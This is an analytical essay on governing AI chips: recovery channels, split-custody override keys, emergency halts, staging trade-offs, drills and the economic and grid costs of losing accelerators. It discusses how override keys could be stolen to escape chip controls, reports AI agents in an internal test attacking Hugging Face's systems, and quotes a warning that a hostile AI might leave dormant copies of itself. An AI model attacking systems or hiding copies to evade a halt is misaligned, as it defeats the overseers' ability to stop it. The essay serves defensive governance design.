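Designers sometimes deliberately require physical access for recovery. OpenTitan's *Bootstrap Protocol*, for an open-source security chip, starts only when someone has access to certain pins, which keeps out remote attackers. An intruder on site still cannot run unauthorised code, but can erase the chip, and someone then has to visit it again to restore it.

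An illustration shows how much the need for a visit matters. One million chips in eight-chip servers fill 125,000 servers. At 15 minutes each, the repairs take

125,000 × 0.25 = 31,250 hours.

Two hundred technicians working eight-hour days provide 1,600 hours of labor a day, so they need about 20 days to unlock all the chips, and the average chip stays locked for about ten. CrowdStrike's customers had to do this kind of work by hand in 2024.

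The 15 minutes is plausible for the software alone. NVIDIA estimates that updating the switch trays that link GPUs in its GB200 racks takes 12 minutes for the BMC and 4 minutes for the startup firmware. A technician could save time by starting several updates at once. But if security procedures and sealed casings raised the hands-on time to an hour, the same team would need 78 days.

Now suppose the operators can repair servers over the network in batches of 1,000, at 20 minutes a batch. They finish in about 42 hours. If 5% of the servers don't respond, the technicians can repair those 6,250 in one more day. A remote channel that works on 95% of servers saves far more time than doubling the staff, unless the original fault disables that channel too.

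### Facebook's outage of October 2021

This happened to Facebook on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. A checking tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug (Facebook, 2021).

Facebook's domain name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, automatically withdrew from the internet when they lost contact with the data centres. Many of the tools engineers used to investigate outages depended on those servers and stopped working too. The out-of-band network was also down, for reasons Facebook does not give.

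Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but its own security slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees were also locked out of their offices because their digital badges had failed. The outage lasted more than five hours, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021).

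Facebook had long run "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never simulated losing the backbone. The drills still helped during recovery, when engineers had to restore the load gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Governed chips would also need to be unlocked gradually, because 10,000 B200s, at a maximum of 1,200 watts each, could add 12 megawatts in one hall if unlocked together.

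Facebook concluded in its account of the outage that the extra security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may be right for a social network that is down for an afternoon, but it is less clear for chips that could stay locked for weeks.

### The safe that would not open

The DNSSEC signatures described earlier ultimately depend on the root key of the internet's domain name system. IANA, which manages the key, stores it in hardware security modules inside safes at two sites, in California and Virginia. Every three months, staff and trusted representatives from around the world meet at one of the sites to sign the next quarter's keys.

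On 11 February 2020, the day before a Root Key Signing Key ceremony in California, staff doing routine maintenance found that a safe's lock had failed (IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020)). The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reports that a locksmith spent 20 hours drilling out the lock and that the ceremony was delayed for the first time in ten years. Davies's *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) set a new start about three days after the original one.

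Ten years of ceremonies held on time did not guarantee that the lock would open for the next one. The check on 11 February found the fault too late to keep to the schedule. Internet users did not notice, because IANA still had time before the new signatures were needed and had a complete second site available. If a chip authority had renewed its licences only on the day they expired, the same delay would have locked its fleet.

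The next ceremony was harder to arrange because the pandemic stopped the representatives from travelling. The board of ICANN, IANA's parent organisation, saw a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet (Murphy, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, 2020). Four representatives sent their safe-deposit keys to staff, who acted for them (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). The plan was to sign nine months of keys instead of three. The arrangement was sensible, but it gave one organisation's staff keys that separate people were supposed to hold.

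### Override keys and their safeguards

Recovery firmware cannot help a chip that works properly but lacks valid permission. A newly signed update or licence would normally unlock it. An override key is a closely guarded credential for emergencies when the signers cannot issue either in time, perhaps because their service is down, they have lost their keys or they cannot agree.

Split custody divides control of the key among several people, so that no one can use it alone. As an invented example, suppose seven custodians each have a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency and a 1% chance per year of having their share stolen, with all these events independent.

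| Shares needed | Chance that too few custodians respond | Chance per year that a thief gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 1 in 10 million | 6.8% |
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | 1 in 480 million |

Requiring approval from three of seven custodians for an override looks like a good compromise, but the pandemic shows how one event can make most of them unavailable at the same time, so they should be able to act without travelling.

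Custodians can limit the damage from a leak by signing a separate code for each chip, tied to its serial number and valid once. A thief with the whole key could still produce codes for every chip. The signing device might therefore cap the number it issues, say at 50,000 a day. A thief with access to the device for one day could then unlock only 5% of a million chips, but a legitimate recovery of all the chips would take 20 days, the same time it would take to send out technicians. A better rule might let three custodians issue codes up to the cap and require five to lift it.

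Each override should expire after a few days. The chip should measure those days in running time, because a fault in the calendar clock may have caused the lock. As with a grace period, a restart must not reset the count.

A public log of every code would make secret use much harder. Chips could refuse any code without a log operator's signature, but then the log would also have to work during the emergency. Accepting a signature from any one of several independent logs would reduce this risk. Caliptra records settings such as debug access in the identity that a chip proves to outsiders. If a governed chip also recorded an active override there, an inspector could find it remotely even if the log had failed.

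The custodians would also need practice, because an override key might go unused for years, whereas IANA uses its root key every quarter. They could unlock a few real chips each quarter with the usual network, login system and signing service switched off. Each drill would bring the key out of storage and give a thief an opportunity, though the codes from the drill would not work on any chip outside the test.

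### A key that can unlock every chip

If fewer than k parties control an override key, they can bypass k-of-n approval. They could cancel the rules, and so could anyone who stole the key. A state would have little reason to accept limits on its own chips if a rival might obtain the key and escape the rules.

One reply is to restrict the override key so that it would only let a chip run for three days under the last ruleset it had accepted. The key would not unlock the chip completely or write new rules. If a licence has lapsed, the last accepted ruleset is the current one, and every limit stays in force. If the current ruleset is faulty, the chip has already accepted it, so it has to go back to the one before.

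Going back to the previous ruleset can loosen a rule, as with the reverts signed in advance. If the authority had just lowered the cap from 10^26 operations to 10^25, 100,000 H100s could do about five times as many operations in three days under the old cap as the new one allows. Each chip should therefore accept only one override per ruleset. If the faulty ruleset was the first to contain a cap, going back would remove the cap, so the chip should use a baseline ruleset instead.

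The narrower key does not fully remove the risk that someone will cancel the rules, because it could also restart chips that the authority had stopped on purpose. Chips could reject an override after a stop that the signers had marked as deliberate, but then the key could not undo a deliberate stop that turned out to be a mistake.

Theft of the override key would do less damage, because the thief could not impose new rules and could sell each owner only three days of extra freedom. The override should change only the rules, not the firmware, because an owner could use a known flaw in old firmware to remove the controls permanently. Chips with broken firmware would therefore still need the recovery channel.

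A three-day override may also be too short. In the earlier example, the slowest of five signers took 72 hours to approve a repair, which would leave no time to deliver it before the chips locked again. A longer override would give the signers more time, but it would also give a thief more time.

Extending the current rules and restoring an earlier ruleset carry different enough risks that the authority could set a different threshold for each. Three of the seven custodians might be enough to approve an extension, and the public log would expose anyone who used one to avoid a stricter update. Restoring an earlier ruleset could require five.

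## Emergency halts and the delay that staging imposes

Recovery channels and override keys help after a mistaken stop, while a staged rollout makes one less likely. But staging takes time, and an authority that wants to stop dangerous AI work may have very little. On the schedule with four-day pauses described earlier, an order to halt all training would not reach the last 90% of chips until day 12. If the authority skipped the stages, a faulty order would reach every chip at once.

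### Who proposes emergency halts

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, want authorities to be able to quickly shut down a data centre that is running a rogue AI or being used for a large cyberattack. They think this is fairly simple while the AI is confined to data centres, but may be impossible once it has spread to personal computers. They rate data-centre-level controls as technically ready and controls built into chips as far from ready.

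Other proposals also call for speed without giving a number of hours. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a project might have to pause training "on very short notice". The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends "rapid and flexible" containment measures. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions, and proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents that no AI intends.

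*The Closing Window* (2026) considers a slower kind of restraint, a standing limit on the computing power used for training, under which people could keep using existing models. An authority would usually have time to introduce such a limit in stages.

Governments have also begun to consider emergency powers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to suspend or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Qualifying incidents include unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. In Britain, Alex Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, a proposed amendment to a cyber security bill, would let ministers shut down data centres. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*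 (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called for similar powers. The government rejected the idea in September because blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC. China issued official guidance in September 2025 on responding to security emergencies in generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

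Few of these powers exist in law. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when work could resume.

### Licence length and the speed of a halt

An authority that licenses chips can halt them by refusing renewals. This works even if the owner would block a stop signal, but each chip keeps running until its current licence expires. The table assumes that expiry dates are evenly spread and that chips renew at the last moment.

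| Licence length | Chips stopped after 24 hours | Half the fleet stopped | Whole fleet stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 7 days | 14% | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 3% | 15 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 1% | 45 days | 90 days |

With 90-day licences, a refusal to renew works like a very slow staged rollout. If the authority refused the wrong chips, it could find out after about 1% of them had stopped. But 100,000 H100s could reach the 10^26 cap in less than six days, so refusing to renew would be almost useless in an emergency. Daily licences would be fast enough for many emergencies, but the whole fleet would lock whenever the signing service was down for a day.

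Petrie and colleagues suggest that the authority could shorten the interval between compulsory updates if necessary. The authority would have to do this before the emergency, because the shorter interval reaches a chip only when its owner installs an update.

Cutting the power is a quicker way to halt chips with Petrie's embedded off-switch, because it cancels whatever permission a chip had left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses disconnecting a data centre from its main and backup supplies, which outsiders could check from its power use. This would also stop any important non-AI computing in the building, so the paper recommends keeping AI and non-AI computing separate. Disconnection also requires an operator who cooperates, or officials who can get into the site.

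A sensible authority would probably use both methods. A signed stop order would reach cooperative owners within minutes, and refused renewals would eventually stop the rest. Staging would delay only the stop order.

### When staging pays

A simple model shows what the delay is worth. Let f be the chance that the order is faulty, L the loss if a faulty order reaches the whole fleet, s the share of that loss that occurs before staging catches the fault, and T the delay in hours. If each hour of delay costs c, staging pays when

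f × L × (1 − s) > c × T.

L should include only damage that the order was not meant to do, such as stopping chips at hospitals that the authority had exempted or leaving chips unable to restart afterwards. It should exclude damage from stopping the intended chips, which occurs with or without staging.

Suppose f is 2%, L is $10 billion, s is 1% and T is 24 hours (all invented figures). Staging then saves an expected $198 million, and the break-even cost of delay is

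$198 million / 24 = $8.25 million an hour.

The authority should stage the order if the delay would do less harm than staging would prevent. If the delay would do more harm, the authority should send the order everywhere at once.

Another option is a very short trial. Microsoft's engineers found that most catastrophic faults on Azure appeared within an hour of an update, so such a trial might capture much of the benefit. Suppose a one-hour trial avoids 80% of the expected loss from a faulty order. The table adds the remaining expected loss to the loss from waiting.

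| Cost of each hour's delay | No staging | One-hour trial | 24-hour trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $200 million | $41 million | $26 million |
| $10 million | $200 million | $50 million | $242 million |
| $100 million | $200 million | $140 million | $2.4 billion |
| $500 million | $200 million | $540 million | $12 billion |

The full day is worthwhile only if delay costs less than about $1.7 million an hour. The one-hour trial is the best choice if delay costs between that and $160 million an hour. The 80% is a guess, though, and a one-hour trial would miss any fault that appears only when chips restart, unless it included a restart.

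Even a long trial cannot show whether the danger is real. If the authority issues a correctly written order because of a false report, the canary chips stop as they should and the trial looks like a success. The 2% therefore has to exclude mistaken reasons for a halt, which need a separate check.

### Catastrophic and uncertain harms

Suppose the authority thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a day's delay would lead to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of waiting is $1 billion a day, or about $42 million an hour. That is five times the break-even figure for a 24-hour trial, but a one-hour trial is still worthwhile. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the expected cost of waiting rises to about $417 million an hour, and the authority should not stage the order at all.

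The answer depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose half of the authority's advisers put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at one in 1,000 and the other half at one in 100,000. The average is about one in 2,000, so waiting costs about $21 million an hour and the 24-hour trial is too slow. If the authority instead used the geometric mean, one in 10,000, waiting would cost about $4.2 million an hour and the 24-hour trial would look better than no staging. The plain average is right for minimising expected loss, but it lets the most alarmed advisers largely determine the result. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could use the model to justify skipping every check.

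Agreed criteria for declaring an emergency would limit this somewhat, but Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

Two details could make waiting less harmful than it is in the model. First, harm may not build up evenly. If a dangerous model will finish training in six hours, a one-hour trial does no harm, but a seven-hour trial could be disastrous. Second, a halt may cover only some of the chips that matter. The British government's objection is relevant here because if the same dangerous work continues abroad, an early halt at home prevents less harm, and the authority loses less by testing its order.

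### How real stops have gone

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the times, partly from a source at Anthropic. At 1 p.m. the government told the company to take the models down within 90 minutes. The formal letter came at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to one of the models, Fable, by about 10 p.m.

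The stop therefore took about nine hours, half of them before the letter arrived. A one-hour trial could have run during that time without delaying anything. An authority for AI chips could run such a trial by sending its draft order to a few rented chips as soon as it began to consider a halt, and let it continue while officials debated.

The order also affected users it did not target, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and so withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had worried the government. A halt for chips could overreach in the same way if the chips could not identify the jobs it covered. The case involved one order to one company about access to models, so it is weak evidence of how quickly dozens of chip owners would respond.

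An incident in July shows how hard it can be to identify which chips to halt. During an internal test, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A chip authority that wanted to intervene during those four days would not have known which chips to stop. It would have been tempted to stop far too many, which makes L larger just when the pressure to skip staging is greatest.

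Failing to stop a system may be a more common mistake than stopping one wrongly. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases retained. This doesn't show that wrongful stops are rare, because a collection of incidents of harm from AI would mostly leave them out.

Gruetzemacher compares AI circuit breakers to the automatic halts on stock exchanges and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. The comparison is useful for the idea of a quick reset but weaker for the trigger. Exchange staff can measure falling prices and reactor operators can measure temperature, but there is no agreed measurement that shows an AI is out of control.

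An unreliable trigger would cause many false halts. As an invented example, suppose a detector checks the fleet once an hour and wrongly calls for a halt once in 100,000 checks, while a real emergency happens once in 50 years. The detector would cause a false halt about every 11 years, so roughly four halts in five would be false. Publishing the trigger could also encourage a developer close to setting it off to rush to finish a training run before the halt. Automatic halts therefore seem better suited to a single cluster than to a whole fleet.

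### Halt rules prepared in advance

The authority could write its halt rules in advance, send them to every chip through an ordinary staged rollout, and leave them inactive. In an emergency, it would send only a short signed order to activate one of them. Chatham House, a London think tank, similarly argues that states should agree on crisis tools beforehand so that they can act without negotiating first.

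Several dormant rules would be better than one. The *AI Kill Switch Act* lists graduated measures that regulators should consider, including slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it and moving the work that depends on it to a backup. A chip could hold one rule that slows large training jobs, another that stops them, and a third that stops everything except a list of approved models. The authority could then choose a milder halt when it was unsure, and a mistake would do less damage.

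If preparation reduced the chance of a faulty order from 2% to 0.1%, the break-even cost of delay for a 24-hour trial would fall from $8.25 million an hour to about $410,000. Skipping the trial would then be reasonable in most real emergencies.

Collecting signatures adds to the delay from staging. If all five signers in the earlier example had to approve a halt, the slowest would hold it up for three days. The signers could instead approve the dormant rules unanimously in advance and let any two signers activate a rule. That would be much faster, but two governments, or a thief with two keys, could then stop every chip.

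A dormant rule can also hide a fault until someone activates it, as Google's quota check did in 2025.

### Drills

Sobel's amendment would require data centres to maintain secure channels for shutdown orders and to hold regular exercises to make sure they could receive and carry out an order. A useful drill for governed chips would actually stop some of them and then restart them.

If drills stopped every chip for ten minutes four times a year, the fleet would lose less than 0.01% of its computing time. Restarting large jobs would add to this loss, so operators could hold the drills during planned maintenance.

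By the rule of three, the authority would need about 300 drills without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of orders fail. With quarterly drills, a fleet of 100 clusters would complete 400 cluster drills a year, which is good evidence about faults that affect clusters separately. But if one order starts each quarterly drill, staff would write and sign an order only four times a year, and the authority would need 75 years to test those steps 300 times. It could get there sooner by sending small drills to different clusters every day, with staff drafting each order from scratch.

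A drill could cause a mass stoppage if someone sent it to the wrong chips, so each drill order should list the chips it covers and end after ten minutes. Chips should also reject any drill that names more than, say, 1% of the fleet. Staff need an unmistakable way to tell a drill from a real order, because regular practice could lead them to ignore a real one.

### Saving work before the chips stop

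A halt does less damage if jobs can resume from where they stopped. Training software commonly saves checkpoints, which are copies of a model and its progress. If a job on 10,000 chips saves one every hour, a sudden halt destroys half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours. Delaying the halt by ten minutes to save a final checkpoint would avoid most of that loss.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require a company to preserve the system's model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which investigators would want as much as the owner. But a saved copy of a dangerous model could also be stolen or restarted. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI working against its operators might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. Chips could encrypt the saved copy so that only approved chips could load it, as Petrie and colleagues propose for protecting model weights. If the authority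 suspected that the AI was acting against the halt, it should probably give no warning and accept the lost work.

Saved checkpoints do little for people who are using a finished model when it stops. A hospital that relies on such a model needs another model or a way to work without one, and an exemption or a backup would help it far more than checkpoints would.

### Halts that expire unless renewed

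The authority could also limit each halt to a few hours, after which chips would resume work unless they received a renewal. A mistaken halt would then end even if the authority had lost contact with the chips.

If the $10 billion loss assumes a ten-day stoppage and builds up evenly, a halt that expires after six hours would cost $250 million, and the break-even cost of delay for a 24-hour trial would fall to about $206,000 an hour. The authority could halt first and use the six hours to investigate. A fault that prevents chips from restarting could last longer, because a crashed chip cannot act on an expiry time, so the drills would have to test the restart with particular care.

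*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends requiring increasingly senior approval for longer pauses in training. Similarly, an authority could let any two of its five signers halt chips for up to six hours, but require three signers for a halt of up to three days and all five for anything longer. It should also limit how often the same two signers can use the short halt, or they could keep the fleet stopped by issuing one short halt after another.

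The US and British proposals contain no such expiry. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that received a mistaken order could wait a week for its first ruling. Sobel's amendment requires a report to Parliament within seven days and lets the High Court cancel the order or award compensation. However, a data centre must complete an incident review before it can restart.

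The argument for keeping chips off until someone approves a restart is that the danger may outlast the halt. Gruetzemacher argues that relaxing containment before removing the threat brings back the original situation. If a halt expired because the signers could not agree to renew it, dangerous work could resume. The authority could reduce this risk by having the chips return for another few days to a baseline ruleset that allows approved models but not large training runs.

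The stop order should suspend each chip's licence but leave it stored on the chip, so that the whole fleet does not need new licences at once when the halt ends. Petrie's off-switch, which cuts the power to chips, would not allow this.

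## Estimating the cost of losing a large share of AI accelerators

The break-even figures for emergency halts depended on an invented loss of $10 billion if a faulty order reached the whole fleet. A better estimate would be based on the number of accelerators in use, the value of their work and how long they would be out of service. Researchers have estimated the number of accelerators fairly well, but the value of their work is still largely guesswork.

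### How many accelerators there are and who owns them

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to service, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running at that point. The total is probably much larger by now.

The unit here is the H100-equivalent, a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. A total in H100-equivalents therefore differs from the number of physical chips. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

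Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025 at 65.5%, with Google's chips second at about 22%.

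A mistake by one operator could stop at most about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, while faulty firmware for every Nvidia chip might stop more than half. The firmware could do a lot of damage by reaching only a few firms, because four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI cites.

All the totals are estimates based on company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in those for Amazon's own chips.

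### Training jobs and live services

Five leading AI developers use less than half of this computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI that add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or 38% of the 16 million. Other chips rank advertisements and posts, improve search results, or run jobs for firms that rent them. A mass lockout would affect these uses as well as chatbots.

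Large clusters save regular checkpoints (Uptime Institute, 2026), so a training job that stops for a day finishes only about a day late. The developer loses chip time and perhaps some of its lead over rivals, but no customer loses a service. Losing only some of the chips can still stop a lot of training, because one locked chip can halt a large job.

People and firms use trained models continuously, and much of that work cannot wait. A programmer may be able to return to a task the next day, but a customer who gets no answer may go elsewhere, and a hospital cannot postpone an urgent case.

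A developer that uses its chips for both research and serving users could protect its services from some losses by suspending research. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving its roughly one billion users, so it could in principle lose half its chips and keep its services running by suspending all research. This would leave no spare capacity for busy hours, and it assumes that the surviving chips could run the services. A company that only serves models could not protect its services this way.

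### AI service outages in September and November 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had service problems. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that some of Grok's services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted 34 minutes, and later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem.

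SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents some of SpaceX's capacity, according to Epoch AI, so the two failures may have been connected, but neither company has confirmed this. Outages at individual services are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) calls it unusual for all three to fail together. For a few hours, users who switched from one of these services to another might have found it failing too.

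ChatGPT had a longer outage on 25 November. It lasted 4 hours 24 minutes and affected only some users, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). Both outages were partial and ended within hours, so they tell us little about a week without service. The reports also do not estimate what users lost.

### Nineteen days without two models

The withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lasted much longer, from 12 June to 1 July. As Bracy explains in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the government's order targeted foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, but every user lost access.

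The order is poor evidence of what a shortage of computing power would cost, because it disabled no chips and covered only the two newest models. Users could still switch to an older Anthropic model or a rival's, and the providers had the hardware to run them. Public accounts of the case focus on law and trade, and seem not to cover how many users switched or how well the substitutes worked.

The 12 June case shows that users may not know how long a loss of access will last. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that no coherent framework governed when the government could use this power. A firm that expects a model back tomorrow will probably wait, while one that expects to wait a month may pay to rebuild its software around another model. After 12 June, customers had little basis for choosing between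 waiting and rebuilding.

Losses may continue after service returns, because even an accidental mass lockout could drive buyers towards chips that no authority can disable. An unnamed technology industry source described a similar worry to Axios, saying that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. The source's industry has an interest in this argument because it wants to sell AI abroad, but the worry is reasonable.

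### Why switching fails when everyone loses chips

When one provider fails, its customers need spare capacity at the others, and this runs out quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of all accelerators are busy and the idle 10% are spread evenly across providers. Work and capacity in the table are percentages of the world's total.

| Capacity lost | Work displaced | Idle capacity left | Share of displaced work that fits |
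|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| 20% | 18% | 8% | 44% |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 11% |

A larger failure displaces more work and also disables some of the spare chips that could have done it. Even in the 10% case, moving the work would be difficult in practice, because customers would need new contracts, copies of their data in the right place and software that runs on another maker's chips.

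Using several AI companies gives less protection than it seems to. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, and SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A hospital with contracts for two models might be relying on a single data centre, or on two data centres that use the same firmware.

### What a sudden stop could do to the power grid

Accelerators use so much electricity that stopping many of them at once could disturb the power supply. Grid operators must continuously match generation to demand, and a sudden fall in demand raises the grid's frequency and voltage.

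The first well-documented warning came from Virginia on 10 July 2024, when data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid at the same time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, describes the cause in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A device on a transmission line failed, and automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service. Each failed attempt caused another dip in voltage, for a total of six in 82 seconds.

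Many of the data centres had a control that counted these dips. After three in a minute, it typically moved the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. The line's equipment and the data centres' controls both worked as designed, but nobody had planned for the combination. Operators brought the voltage back to normal, and NERC advised grid companies to study how much demand they could lose this way.

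A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. After a line fault in Virginia, data centres drawing almost 3,000 megawatts moved to backup power. The voltage rose so much that a second group, drawing about 1,100 megawatts, left the grid about a minute later. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts. The sites returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

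PJM, the regional grid operator, reported in August that the event had not significantly affected reliability. By November, when it was asking for new rules, PJM (2026) described such events as serious threats to the grid. Both could be fair, since the operators coped with this event but might not cope with one twice the size. The data centres' computers presumably kept running on backup power, so the event is better evidence about the grid than about losses to users.

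In May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) listed seven "essential actions" for grid companies, but did not make them mandatory. A first set of binding standards, for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more, was moving towards adoption in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's proposal would require large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances, starting with new sites in January 2027, and would give existing sites a year to comply.

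These connection rules would do little about a faulty ruleset, because a data centre full of locked chips could stay connected, as the rules require, while its demand collapsed. NERC addresses this problem more directly in its May guidance by asking planners to study sudden drops in demand that customers cause themselves, and to find out how fast each site's demand can rise or fall.

The sudden drop in electricity demand could be large enough to matter to a grid. OpenAI reported using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each of its estimated H100-equivalents. At that rate, losing half of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents would cut demand by up to 8.7 gigawatts. The loss would be spread over many grids, and locked chips would still draw some power. But ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, considers 3.2 gigawatts the largest sudden loss of demand its grid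 frequency could safely withstand. About 2.9 million H100-equivalents in Texas would draw that much power.

A governed chip could lower its power gradually when it locks. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) evaluates GPU firmware that limits how fast power can change, software that runs extra work to smooth the changes, and energy storage in the racks. If a bad update crashed the firmware, the storage would be the safest of the three to rely on.

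### Rental value as a lower bound

Rent gives a simple minimum for the value of lost chip time, because a customer who pays $3 for an hour presumably expects at least $3 of benefit. For five million accelerators at an assumed $3 an hour, the daily loss is

5,000,000 × $3 × 24 = $360 million.

If these are H100-equivalents, losing Google's entire stock would cost about that much. The price is an assumption, but OpenAI's spending gives a rough check. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If it had an average of one million H100-equivalents during 2025, it paid about $1.90 an hour for each. Smaller customers probably pay more.

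The minimum holds only for chips that would have been busy. A company with idle chips could catch up after a short outage, so it might lose less than the rental value. At $3 an hour, stopping all 16 million H100-equivalents for ten days would cost about $11.5 billion, close to the $10 billion assumed for a faulty halt.

Users' losses could be many times larger. The CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion, about 25 times CrowdStrike's own direct expenses. One way to estimate such losses, borrowed from business-interruption insurance, is to multiply the daily income that depends on the failed service by the length of the outage, then subtract what the firm makes up later. A hypothetical firm that earns $1 million a day, depends on AI for a fifth of that income and later recovers half of what it missed would lose $100,000 in a one-day outage.

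The share that depends on AI is the hardest number to find. A firm may not know that a supplier uses a model until the supplier stops delivering. Insurance claims would supply only part of the missing data, because policies commonly pay only after a waiting period of some hours, and many firms have no such cover.

### A tenth of the fleet for a day, or half for a month

Losing 10% of 16 million H100-equivalents for a day removes 38 million hours of chip time. Losing 50% for 30 days removes 5.8 billion hours, or 150 times as much. The cost could rise by more than 150 times, because operators can handle a small shortage by pausing only their least valuable work, but a large shortage would also stop more valuable work.

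As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the least valuable work is worth $3 an hour, the most valuable is worth $30, and the rest is spread evenly between them.

| What the estimate assumes | 10% lost for a day | 50% lost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rental value only, at $3 an hour | $115 million | $17 billion |
| Owners give the remaining chips to the most valuable work | $167 million | $56 billion |
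| Chips fail at random and no work can move | $634 million | $95 billion |

Moving work cuts the loss by almost three-quarters in the small accident, but by only about 40% in the large one. An authority could help hospitals and other essential users arrange priority access in advance, since otherwise the remaining chips would go to whoever could pay most or had the best contract.

The inputs to the table vary a lot in quality:

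| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in use, end of 2025 | 16 million H100-equivalents | Estimated from sales, with an assumed delay before use |
| Share of the fleet lost | 10% or 50% | Chosen for comparison |
| Length of the outage | 1 or 30 days | Chosen for comparison |
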